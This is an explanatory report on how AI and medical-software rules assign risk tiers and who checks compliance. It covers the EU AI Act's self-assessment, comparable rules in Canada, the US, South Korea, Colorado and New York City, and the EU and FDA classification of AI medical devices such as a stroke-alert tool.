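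### A trial run on an emotion recogniser

No provider has yet had to carry out an assessment under these rules, but Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried something similar in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They rebuilt the model behind an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression, and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six aspects of trustworthiness, but they had time to examine only reliability and fairness.

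The original model sorted faces into four emotions and was correct about 54% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When the researchers tested it further, they found that its average confidence in its chosen answer was only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread probability across the four emotions, was 1.38 out of a maximum of 1.39. It was hardly distinguishing between the emotions, even when it picked the right one. The documents recorded the model's accuracy but not this problem.

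They also found that the training images came with no information about age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked for fairness. They added images, labelled them and built a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%, but accuracy before and after was measured on different sets of images, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The new model met the catalogue's criteria for both aspects. It was right for about 70% of white faces and 62% of African-American faces, a gap the researchers considered acceptable. For people over 70, it was right only 46% of the time. The researchers accepted this because they could find no more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They said the problem would have to be fixed before the model was used for other purposes.

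The exercise supports both sides of the argument about self-assessment. The researchers found serious faults in their own system and repaired most of them, but they also decided for themselves which gaps were acceptable and which group mattered less. An outside assessor might have agreed with them, but would have had no stake in the answer. Autischer and colleagues say their exercise is not legal compliance. Emotion recognition falls under biometrics, so a provider could not use internal control for it until the standards exist.

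### What the label requires

It would be wrong to conclude that being high risk changes little for a provider that assesses itself. The firm with the CV tool will have to do all of the following:

- Run a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk and incidents. Smaller firms may do parts of this in a simpler way.
- Write technical documentation and keep it for ten years.
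- Build the tool so that it records its own operation and a person can oversee it.
- Register the tool in a public EU database before selling it.
- Monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could count.

Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower of the two is the maximum for small firms and, under the 2026 amendment, for companies somewhat above the small-business size limit. Employers also have duties, such as telling applicants that they use the tool. By contrast, a provider that can use the exemption for its recruitment program writes one assessment and one database entry.

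The high-risk label therefore greatly increases the provider's workload and legal exposure, but it does not bring in an outside checker or make the provider wait for anyone else's decision. If the tool fails the provider's assessment, the provider must fix it or keep it off the market, but no one else will know that it failed.

Authorities can later demand the documents and data, and in some cases the source code, and can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Where the AI Office is in charge, its officials can also enter premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These strong powers make a false declaration risky if an authority is likely to check, but the market surveillance figures for ordinary products suggest that we can't assume one will.

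Many systems will also escape the requirements for years because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Under the regulation, selling one unit before that date is enough. If the firm sells a single copy of its CV tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design afterwards without any assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For most software the exemption will probably be short, since firms update their products often, but the firm will again be the first to judge whether an update is significant.

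### The argument over self-assessment

The main objection is that a provider controls the evidence about its own product. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, express it as a formal model. A vendor decides how open its system is to checking and how much effort to put into reducing harm. A buyer decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can punish harm only if there is evidence of it. The vendor's expected penalty is

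size of penalty × chance of harm × (evidence from vendor and buyer + independent audit)

The vendor influences much of the evidence because it chooses how open to be. If switching to another system would be expensive, the buyer supplies little evidence, since it could not do much with what it found. The vendor's best choice is then to be exactly as open as buyers require and to reduce harm by less than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance.

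In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces it to 37% when changing systems is expensive and there is no independent audit, and to 27% when switching is cheaper. Adding independent audits as well lowers it to zero, but only because the example gives audits the same effect as certain detection. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper has no data on real vendors. The model shows that harm can continue alongside good paperwork even when everyone behaves rationally, but it does not show how common this is.

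The mechanism seems plausible for CV screening. The employer pays for the tool and cares about filling the post, while the harm falls on applicants, who are as unlikely to notice it as the families in the housing example. However, Burnat and Davidson's argument is not automatically an argument for notified bodies. In the model, evidence helps when the vendor cannot influence it, but the vendor usually chooses and pays its notified body. Surprise tests by a public authority would fit the model better.

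In recital 125 of the Act, the legislators accepted that outside assessment is valuable for complex and risky systems, but they limited it "at least in an initial phase", with an exception for biometrics. Their reason was that the firms that certify products before sale have experience in product safety, and the risks in Annex III are different in kind. An engineer who can test a lift brake has no particular skill in finding out whether a hiring tool disadvantages women.

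The shortage of competent assessors is a serious argument against requiring outside checks. In the example from the previous section, a check that finds only one defect in five reduces the share of defective systems among those that pass from 10% to only 8.2%. The provider would pay fees and wait for a certificate that gave buyers very little information. The certificate might do harm if employers trusted it and stopped looking for problems themselves. Autischer and colleagues also point out that certification bodies lack objective criteria until standards exist.

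But the rule itself partly causes the shortage of assessors. Certification firms have little reason to employ specialists in hiring discrimination while the law doesn't require outside assessment of hiring tools. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to move systems in points 2 to 8 to assessment by notified bodies. It must consider how well internal control has reduced risks and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

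If authorities rarely test self-assessed systems, few failures will come to light, and internal control will appear to work even if it doesn't. To judge whether it works, the Commission would need someone other than the providers to test a random sample of these systems. For a CV tool this would be fairly easy, since a tester can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age and compare the rankings. This test would not require a new notified body or a finished standard.

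### Standards, assessors and dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the systems listed in Annex III, and a year later to AI in products. In July 2026 the legislators moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They said that standards and guidance were late, that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and that keeping the original schedule would have raised costs too much.

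The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, describes the long delays to the standards. The Commission asked the European standardisation bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

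The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The standard helps providers with the first step of internal control. It covers how a company should organise its work, but not the requirements for the AI system itself, such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, so a biometrics provider that follows it perfectly would still need a notified body.

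The standards that would change this were working drafts early in 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. They cover risk management, data quality, bias, cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness, and other topics such as logging and human oversight. The standardisation bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year, and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable vote in the public enquiry, skipping a later stage. In November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who examines complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

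Notified bodies are less ready. Buscemi and colleagues describe their designation as gradual and the member states as unevenly prepared. A body can assess only the kinds of AI it is designated for, and the 2026 amendment introduced codes to define those kinds. One set of codes covers the product law or type of biometrics, and another covers the technology, such as image processing or content generation. An assessor of emotion-recognition cameras would need the code for emotion recognition and probably the one for image processing. This should keep a body from certifying technology it doesn't understand, but it could leave very few assessors for some combinations.

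To fill the gap, the legislators let bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, provided the authorities have already checked certain aspects of the bodies' competence and independence. These bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. If a body applies on the last day, its national authority will have to process the application within those six months, or the body will be unable to assess those products when their makers first need it to.

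## High-impact labels in other public rules, and how far they are followed

Canada, South Korea and the US federal government also place some AI systems in a higher tier. As with the AI Act's internal control, their rules leave most of the checking to the organisation that builds or uses the system. Colorado passed a similar law but repealed it before it took effect. New York City instead makes employers get an outside audit of their hiring tools, and there is more evidence about compliance with its law than with the others.

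| Rule | Who checks | Evidence | Does use wait for the result? | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department, plus experts it picks from level II up | Questionnaire and peer review | Yes | Discipline inside government |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | Tests and an impact assessment | Yes, unless the agency waives the duty | The agency must stop using the system |
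| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The company | Risk management and records | No | Corrective order, then a small fine |
| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | Nobody before use | Notices and explanations to individuals | No | Penalty of up to $20,000 per violation |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Selection rates by sex and race | Yes, but there is no pass mark | Fine for a missing audit, not for a bad result |

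### Canada: four levels set by a questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Deciding who gets a visa or a benefit would be an administrative decision.

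The department first fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Its weighted questions cover the system's design, algorithm and data, and the type of decision and its impact. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I runs up to 25%, level II to 50%, level III to 75% and level IV to 100%.

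At levels I and II, a system may decide a case with no person directly involved, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. A small difference in the answers can therefore determine whether a visa program may refuse applicants by itself, as it can with a score of 50%, or only advise an officer, as with 51%. The department that wants the program also answers the questions, but it cannot lower the level simply by carrying out the safeguards that the level requires. It has to complete a new assessment with updated information about the project.

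Outside scrutiny also increases with the level. Level I systems need no peer review, level II and III systems need review by at least one expert, and level IV systems need review by at least two. The reviewers may come from universities, other public bodies or private contractors. The department finds and selects them, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The reviewers cannot veto a system, but the head of the department must approve a level III system before it operates, and a level IV system needs the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Among the rules in the table, this is the only one that requires a higher authority's permission for the riskiest systems.

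The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete the assessment and publish the results before the system goes into production, and to update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. In the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written before the directive was amended in April 2023, the Secretariat's staff listed the timing of publication and peer review among the directive's challenges. A department that ignores the directive faces measures from the rest of government, such as discipline of its managers, but no fine.

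There seems to be no public audit of how many departments comply. Counting the published assessments would not show this without a list of the systems that should have had one.

### US federal agencies: duties that an agency can waive

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, told agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to apply minimum practices to "high-impact AI". A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum merged the Biden administration's separate categories for rights and safety, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains.

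According to the National Law Review, the main requirements are that an agency test the system before deployment, assess its impact before and during use, train staff to oversee it, and offer remedies or appeals to people affected by its decisions. If a system doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop or pause its use. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document compliance.

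An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system only after concluding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish it with a justification.

Suppose a benefits agency wants a program that flags suspicious claims, and testing it would take eight months. The chief AI officer might waive the test after deciding that the backlog of claims makes the delay unacceptable. The same agency would then have set the test, judged whether it could wait for the results, and excused itself. Publication is the main restraint, since a journalist or a member of Congress can read the reason and object. But an agency that skips the test without filing a waiver leaves no such record, and no government-wide count of waivers or missed practices seems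 to be public.

### South Korea: duties in force, penalties on hold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets transparency duties for generative AI, safety duties for the most powerful models, and further duties for high-impact AI in critical sectors. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system that is both powerful and high-impact has to meet both sets of requirements.

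According to the law firm Shin & Kim, companies work out for themselves whether a system is high-impact, or ask the government. A company with a high-impact system must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, arrange human oversight and keep records. It doesn't need approval before releasing the system.

A company with a worthless risk plan faces light penalties in South Korea. The science ministry can order it to correct the problem, and Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a domestic representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine. The company would therefore normally get an order first, and be fined only if it ignored the order.

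South Korea's government will hold off on both fines and fact-finding investigations under its AI act for at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest, according to Yoo (2026), reporting for the news service MLex. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the grace period as "multi-year" and quotes ministry documents that intend an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The period may help companies that are honestly unsure which tier they are in, but without investigations there will be no official evidence from the first year about how many companies classified their systems correctly.

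### Colorado: a tier repealed before it began

Colorado passed the first comprehensive US state AI law in May 2024. It covered high-risk systems that helped make "consequential decisions" about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. It required developers and the organisations using the systems to take reasonable care, and called for risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments.

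None of that took effect, because legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026 and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Colorado's new law drops the high-risk category. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists no required governance programme. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), the law instead requires that people be told a tool is in use, get an explanation after an adverse outcome, and be able to correct wrong data and obtain a meaningful human review. The new law is broader in one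 respect, because it removes exemptions that some federally regulated companies would have had. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Under the new law, an applicant whom the program rejected because it failed to count her part-time years could learn the reason, correct the record and ask a person to review the decision. An impact assessment in the employer's files would not have given her that remedy. But the program may have made the same mistake with 400 other applicants, most of them parents who had worked part-time. An annual assessment might have uncovered the pattern, whereas the new law depends on each applicant reading the notice and complaining.

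### New York City: looking for the audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

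The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

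Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job applicant could find an employer's audit report and its notice about the tool. They had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Eighteen employers (4.6%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion that people reached. The employer decides whether its own use fits that description, so the study cannot show that the breach rate is about 95%.

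Suppose two employers buy the same program for ranking CVs. One interviews only the top ten candidates, so it needs an audit. The other tells its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several and give it no more weight than any other, so it does not need one. If neither publishes anything, only the first is breaking the law, but their websites look the same, as does that of an employer that uses no software at all. The 373 employers without a posted report could therefore all have been within the law, or nearly all in breach. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance.

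The employer's freedom to decide also affects which audits are published. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may produce results that even, but an employer with a bad result can also stop using the tool, or tell recruiters to give the score less weight, and then has nothing to publish. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to how hiring software treats applicants in general.

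The city's own enforcement has not filled the gap. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, the department had found one case of non-compliance across 32 companies, and the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases that it had missed. Several of the 17 may be at one company, and they are only potential breaches because a missing audit does not by itself prove one. Still, the difference suggests that the department's reviews were missing a lot.

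The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble identifying breaches where employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants can't fill this gap because they rarely complain about software they don't know exists. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

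Better reviews of websites will not remove the ambiguity, but the city could remove much of it by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses hiring software and, if it thinks the law does not apply, to say why. An employer that declared nothing would then be in breach for that alone, and inspectors could check a random sample of the reasons. US federal agencies already do part of this, because they must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. Outsiders can use the inventory to look for missing assessments.

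### Bills before the US Congress

As of December 2026, Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models), none of them law, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Under Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would evaluate models, but no binding federal safety standards would apply, so release would depend mainly on the government not blocking it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make release depend on meeting government safety standards. Government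 evaluators working inside the companies would test models before any deployment, including internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft's emergency powers to halt models would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months.

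## Medical devices: how the class decides the review

Each of the three bills before Congress would let the government hold back a dangerous AI model. The United States has had similar power over medical devices since 1976 and uses it on medical AI. In the European Union, notified bodies decide whether most devices may go on sale. Under both systems, a device's class determines how much evidence its maker must provide before the first sale.

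The same AI tool can go through both. Suppose a tool reads CT scans of the head and sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone when it suspects that a clot has blocked a large artery. A radiologist reads every scan but might take an hour to reach this one, and brain tissue dies while the artery is blocked.

### Software in the EU: Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally Class IIa. It is Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is Class IIa, or IIb if it follows vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All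 other software is Class I.

Under Rule 11, the software's class depends on how bad the consequences of a decision could be. Like the AI Act's tiers, the class does not reflect how often the software is wrong.

| Class | Example | What the notified body examines before sale | Clinical investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | App that calculates fertile days for a couple trying to conceive | Nothing | Not normally |
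| IIa | Program that ranks treatment options for a doctor | Quality system, and the file of at least one representative device per category | Only if other clinical data are not enough |
| IIb | App that detects abnormal heartbeats to guide a doctor's diagnosis | Quality system, and the file of at least one representative device per narrower group | Only if other clinical data are not enough |
| III | Program that diagnoses acute stroke from scans to guide treatment | Quality system, and the file of every device | Required, with exceptions |

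For devices in Class IIa and above, the usual procedure resembles module H (full quality assurance), but the notified body also reads technical files, which contain the design, risk analysis, test results and clinical evaluation. If a firm has ten similar Class IIa programs, the notified body might examine one file before sale and sample others in later years. If the programs were Class III, it would examine all ten files before sale. After certification, the notified body audits the firm every year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

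Makers in every class must write a clinical evaluation, which gathers the evidence that the device is safe and works in patients. For Class IIa or IIb software, a maker can often use published research and tests on old scans with known diagnoses instead of running a new study. For Class III, the regulation requires a clinical investigation, which tries the device on people under a study plan, for instance by running the stroke tool on scans as patients arrive and recording what happens to them. The main exceptions are devices equivalent to one already on the market and older devices that already have enough clinical data. If the equivalent device belongs to a competitor, the maker needs a contract giving it access to the competitor's technical files, which few competitors would sign.

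The regulation does not specify how much clinical evidence is enough. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) cites an interview study in which a consultant, asked when clinical evidence is sufficient, replied that "no one knows". Outsiders can rarely judge the evidence for themselves. For example, one notified body refused to release clinical data because it considered them commercially sensitive.

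### Which class the stroke tool gets

Guidance from the member states' device authorities places software in Class III if it diagnoses acute stroke from images for use in treatment decisions. The maker of the alert tool could argue that its product only moves a scan up the queue and does not diagnose anything. The same guidance places software for triage in a critical situation in Class IIb.

The maker's description of the tool's purpose can therefore determine the tool's class. If the instructions say the tool "detects strokes", the notified body must read its file and the maker probably has to run a clinical investigation. If they say it "prioritises scans for review", the notified body might examine a similar product's file instead, and old scans might be enough evidence. The notified body can challenge the description, and a national authority settles any dispute about the class. But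 a tired doctor may treat the absence of an alert as a diagnosis, whatever the instructions say.

In both classes, the maker needs a certificate before it can sell the tool. If a notified body refuses to issue one, the maker has to disclose the refusal when it applies to another body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. The notified body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate.

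Many products on the market have not gone through this procedure yet. Under the previous rules, makers could assess much of their own software. MedTech Dive reports that the transition to the current rules runs until 2027 or 2028, depending on the class. The EU had too few notified bodies to do the work early on, but by October 2025 it had 51.

### The American classes and routes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also uses three classes, but the law defines them partly by how much is known about the device. According to an FDA (2025) notice on radiology software, a device is Class I if general controls are enough to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. These controls apply to all devices and include registering with the agency and reporting injuries. Class II devices need more than general controls, but regulators know enough about them to write special controls,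 such as performance standards or patient registries. A device is Class III if there is too little information to write adequate controls and it supports life, is substantially important in preventing impaired health, or might pose an unreasonable risk.

A new type of device automatically starts in Class III, even if it looks harmless. This is an example of the high-risk default described earlier.

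| Route | Used mainly for | What the maker must show | Who decides before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Most of Class I, some of Class II | That it follows the controls, if inspectors ask | Nobody |
| 510(k) clearance | Most of Class II | Substantial equivalence to a device legally on the market | FDA |
| De Novo | New types of device with low or moderate risk | That general or special controls are enough for this type | FDA |
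| Premarket approval | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical data | FDA |

In the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, the maker shows that its product has the same intended use as an existing device, called the predicate. The product must also use the same technology, or the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. This usually requires no clinical data, according to Damkjær and colleagues. If the FDA finds that the product is not equivalent, the maker cannot sell it and must submit better evidence or try De Novo or premarket approval.

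Performance can decline under an equivalence standard when each device serves as the predicate for the next. Suppose the FDA accepted new stroke tools that caught up to two percentage points fewer blockages than their predicates. After five generations, a tool could be ten points worse than the original even though every comparison had met the standard. Damkjær and colleagues describe such a chain of equivalence claims among surgical meshes.

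Premarket approval assesses whether the device itself is safe and effective, and takes far longer than 510(k) review. In *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012) reviewed studies of both systems. One study, by an industry institute and a consulting firm, put the average time after 2007 at 27 months for premarket approval and 4.5 months for 510(k). Kramer and colleagues found its methods obscure and open to bias in the industry's favour. A consultant's study of 31 applications found that premarket approval took about 17 months on average, partly because applicants kept amending their submissions.

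Even this route does not always produce strong evidence. Kramer and colleagues cite a study of 78 heart and blood vessel devices that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2007. About two thirds of the applications relied on a single study. The studies had 308 patients on average, and only 27% assigned patients to treatments at random. By the rule of three, if none of 308 patients suffers a complication, its true rate could still be about one in 100. Most of the studies also measured a stand-in for the patient's health, such as whether an artery needed another procedure, instead of survival.

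### The stroke tool at the FDA

Before 2018 there was no predicate for software that alerts a specialist to a suspected stroke, so the first such tool was Class III by default. Its maker, the American company Viz.ai, used the De Novo route, which lets a maker argue that a new type of device belongs in a lower class. Viz.ai tested the tool, ContaCT, on 300 past scans and compared its results with two specialist radiologists' readings. It detected about 88% of the blockages and correctly identified about 90% of the scans without one. The company also showed that the tool alerted specialists about 50 minutes earlier on average than the normal process did.

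In February 2018 the FDA granted the request and put this type of software in Class II. It wrote special controls for the whole type, including tests of accuracy against a reliable diagnosis and evidence that the software speeds up review. These controls limit drift in a chain of predicates, because a later maker cannot rely only on a comparison with the previous tool.

A tool that misses one blockage in eight would be dangerous if doctors relied on it alone. The FDA could accept it because software of this type may not remove scans from the radiologist's queue or mark a spot on the image, and normal care continues for every patient. A tool meant to declare scans clear so that nobody had to read them would have a new intended use, and its maker could not use ContaCT as the predicate.

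Other makers can now bring similar tools to market through 510(k). The same kind of product can therefore be Class II in the United States and, if its maker says it diagnoses, Class III in Europe. Although the European class can be higher, the assessor there is a company that the maker chooses and pays, whereas a public agency reviews every new tool of this type in the United States.

### Class III devices on the lighter route

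For decades, some makers of Class III devices did not have to go through premarket approval. Kramer and colleagues cite figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA received 342 submissions for Class III devices through 510(k), the lighter route, and cleared 228 of them. It received 217 original applications for premarket approval in the same years, so 61% of the combined total went through 510(k).

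The cause was a transitional rule that lasted much longer than planned. When Congress created the classes in 1976, thousands of devices were already on the market. Stopping the sale of every Class III device until its maker had run trials would have left patients without treatment. Congress therefore let each older Class III type stay on the market without premarket approval until the FDA issued a regulation requiring it. Until then, a new device could also use 510(k) if it was equivalent to one of the older ones. A heart device designed in 2005 could avoid premarket approval because something similar had been on sale in 1975.

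Writing each regulation took the FDA a lot of work, and makers had little reason to press for one. In 1990 Congress told the agency to go through the remaining device types and either require premarket approval or move them to a lower class, but in 2009 more than 20 had still not been dealt with. The auditors urged the FDA to finish, and it began a programme to do so that year. In 2012 Congress let it act by order, which is quicker than a full regulation.

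The FDA worked through the list over the following decade. It required premarket approval for automated external defibrillators in 2015 and for metal-on-metal hip implants in 2016. It moved other types down to Class II with special controls, such as electroconvulsive therapy devices for some uses in 2018. Both kinds of decision made the review procedure match the device's class, either by making the procedure stricter or by lowering the class. A later section covers what happened to patients after devices moved down.

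The FDA cleared 67% of the Class III submissions, compared with 90% of the 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices. Reviewers may have examined the Class III devices more closely, or makers may have submitted weaker evidence for them. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations, and Kramer and colleagues note that the auditors did not analyse why so many high-risk devices took the clearance route.

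### A petition to skip review for radiology AI

Nearly all AI devices on the US market came through 510(k), with a small number through De Novo and only a handful through premarket approval. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, about one every working day, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A small change to this route would therefore affect many products.

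The Australian company Harrison.ai, which makes such software, petitioned in October 2025 for a change covering four types: triage software like the stroke tool, image analysers that detect abnormalities, software that helps to diagnose lesions that may be cancer, and software that does both. The change would have let a maker with one clearance release further products without a new 510(k). A triage clearance would have counted only for triage software, while a clearance for any of the other three types would have counted for all three. For example, a firm with cleared software for spotting tooth decay could have released a program that scores lung lesions for cancer, provided that the program did not differ too much from those already on sale.

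In its notice, the FDA lists what it generally considers before exempting a Class II type:

- The type has no significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks.
- People already know well what makes such a device safe and effective.
- Users would notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or the change would not materially increase the risk.
- Changes would be unlikely to put the device in a different class.

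In Harrison.ai's view, a second review of a competent firm mostly adds delay. A firm that had already obtained a clearance would know how to develop and test this kind of software, and radiologists would notice if the software later got worse, since they look at the same images. As safeguards, the company proposed that makers monitor their products after release in proportion to the risk, train users and publish information. All existing special controls would still apply.

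The law treats such a petition as granted if the FDA does not answer within 180 days. The FDA refused this one on 1 April 2026, with less than three weeks left. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports more than 45 public comments, most of which opposed the petition, according to Carey.

The FDA's first reason was that a clearance is a finding about one product. Reviewers compare that product with its predicate, and do not certify that the firm's methods are good or that the firm will use them again. Skill does not transfer easily between medical uses, because each needs its own experts, representative scans and way of establishing the right answer. Software that detects a lesion also needs different tests from software that scores how suspicious a lesion looks, so clearing one provides little evidence about the other.

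The agency then reported from its own files that, over several years, it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one radiology product code, and each time the reasons included problems with performance tests or their results. Many of these firms already had a clearance for similar software. This is direct evidence against the idea that experienced makers no longer need checking. However, the FDA picked the product code and decides what counts as a problem. A flaw in a test means that the maker had not yet shown that the software was good, but it does not prove that the software was bad.

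The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would catch the software's errors. When software flags a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell from the image whether it is cancer, and a biopsy may be the only way to find out. A false alarm could lead to an unnecessary operation before anyone recognised the error. This objection seems strong, since the software is most useful in the cases that radiologists find hard, where they are also less able to spot its mistakes.

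Finally, the maker would have judged the risk of its own product and decided what monitoring that risk required. Under the petition, the FDA would have had no way to evaluate the individual plans. This arrangement would have been close to the internal control that the EU AI Act allows for CV screening, though a regulator would have written the special controls.

The Radiological Society of North America, whose members would use the software, also opposed the petition. RSNA (2026) argued that radiology AI can fail unnoticed, for instance by missing a finding, and that software that works in one hospital may do much worse in another. It said doctors would have to rely on "trust in the developer rather than trust in the evidence". But it agreed with the company that the present rules suit AI badly. Makers often have to leave a model unchanged after clearance, even when an update would keep it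 accurate as patients and scanners change.

Both the FDA and the society prefer another remedy, the predetermined change control plan. The maker's original submission describes future changes and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new 510(k). For example, the stroke tool's maker could retrain it on scans from a new brand of scanner and release the update if it still caught as many blockages on an agreed test set. The maker would run that test itself, but the FDA would have approved the test and the pass mark beforehand. RSNA wants such plans to be compulsory, and wants both hospitals and makers to report problems directly to the FDA.

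### Europe's plan to loosen its rules

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the EU device rules. The proposal aims to reduce the burden on makers, according to the European Parliament (2025). The problems it addresses include uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, writes that the proposal would relax the classification of some devices, end fixed five-year recertification and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable.

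A new wording of Rule 11 is meant to let more software into Class I, although Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity* finds it unclear how much more would qualify. A stroke tool is unlikely to be affected, but a program that helps doctors manage mild conditions might no longer need review by a notified body.

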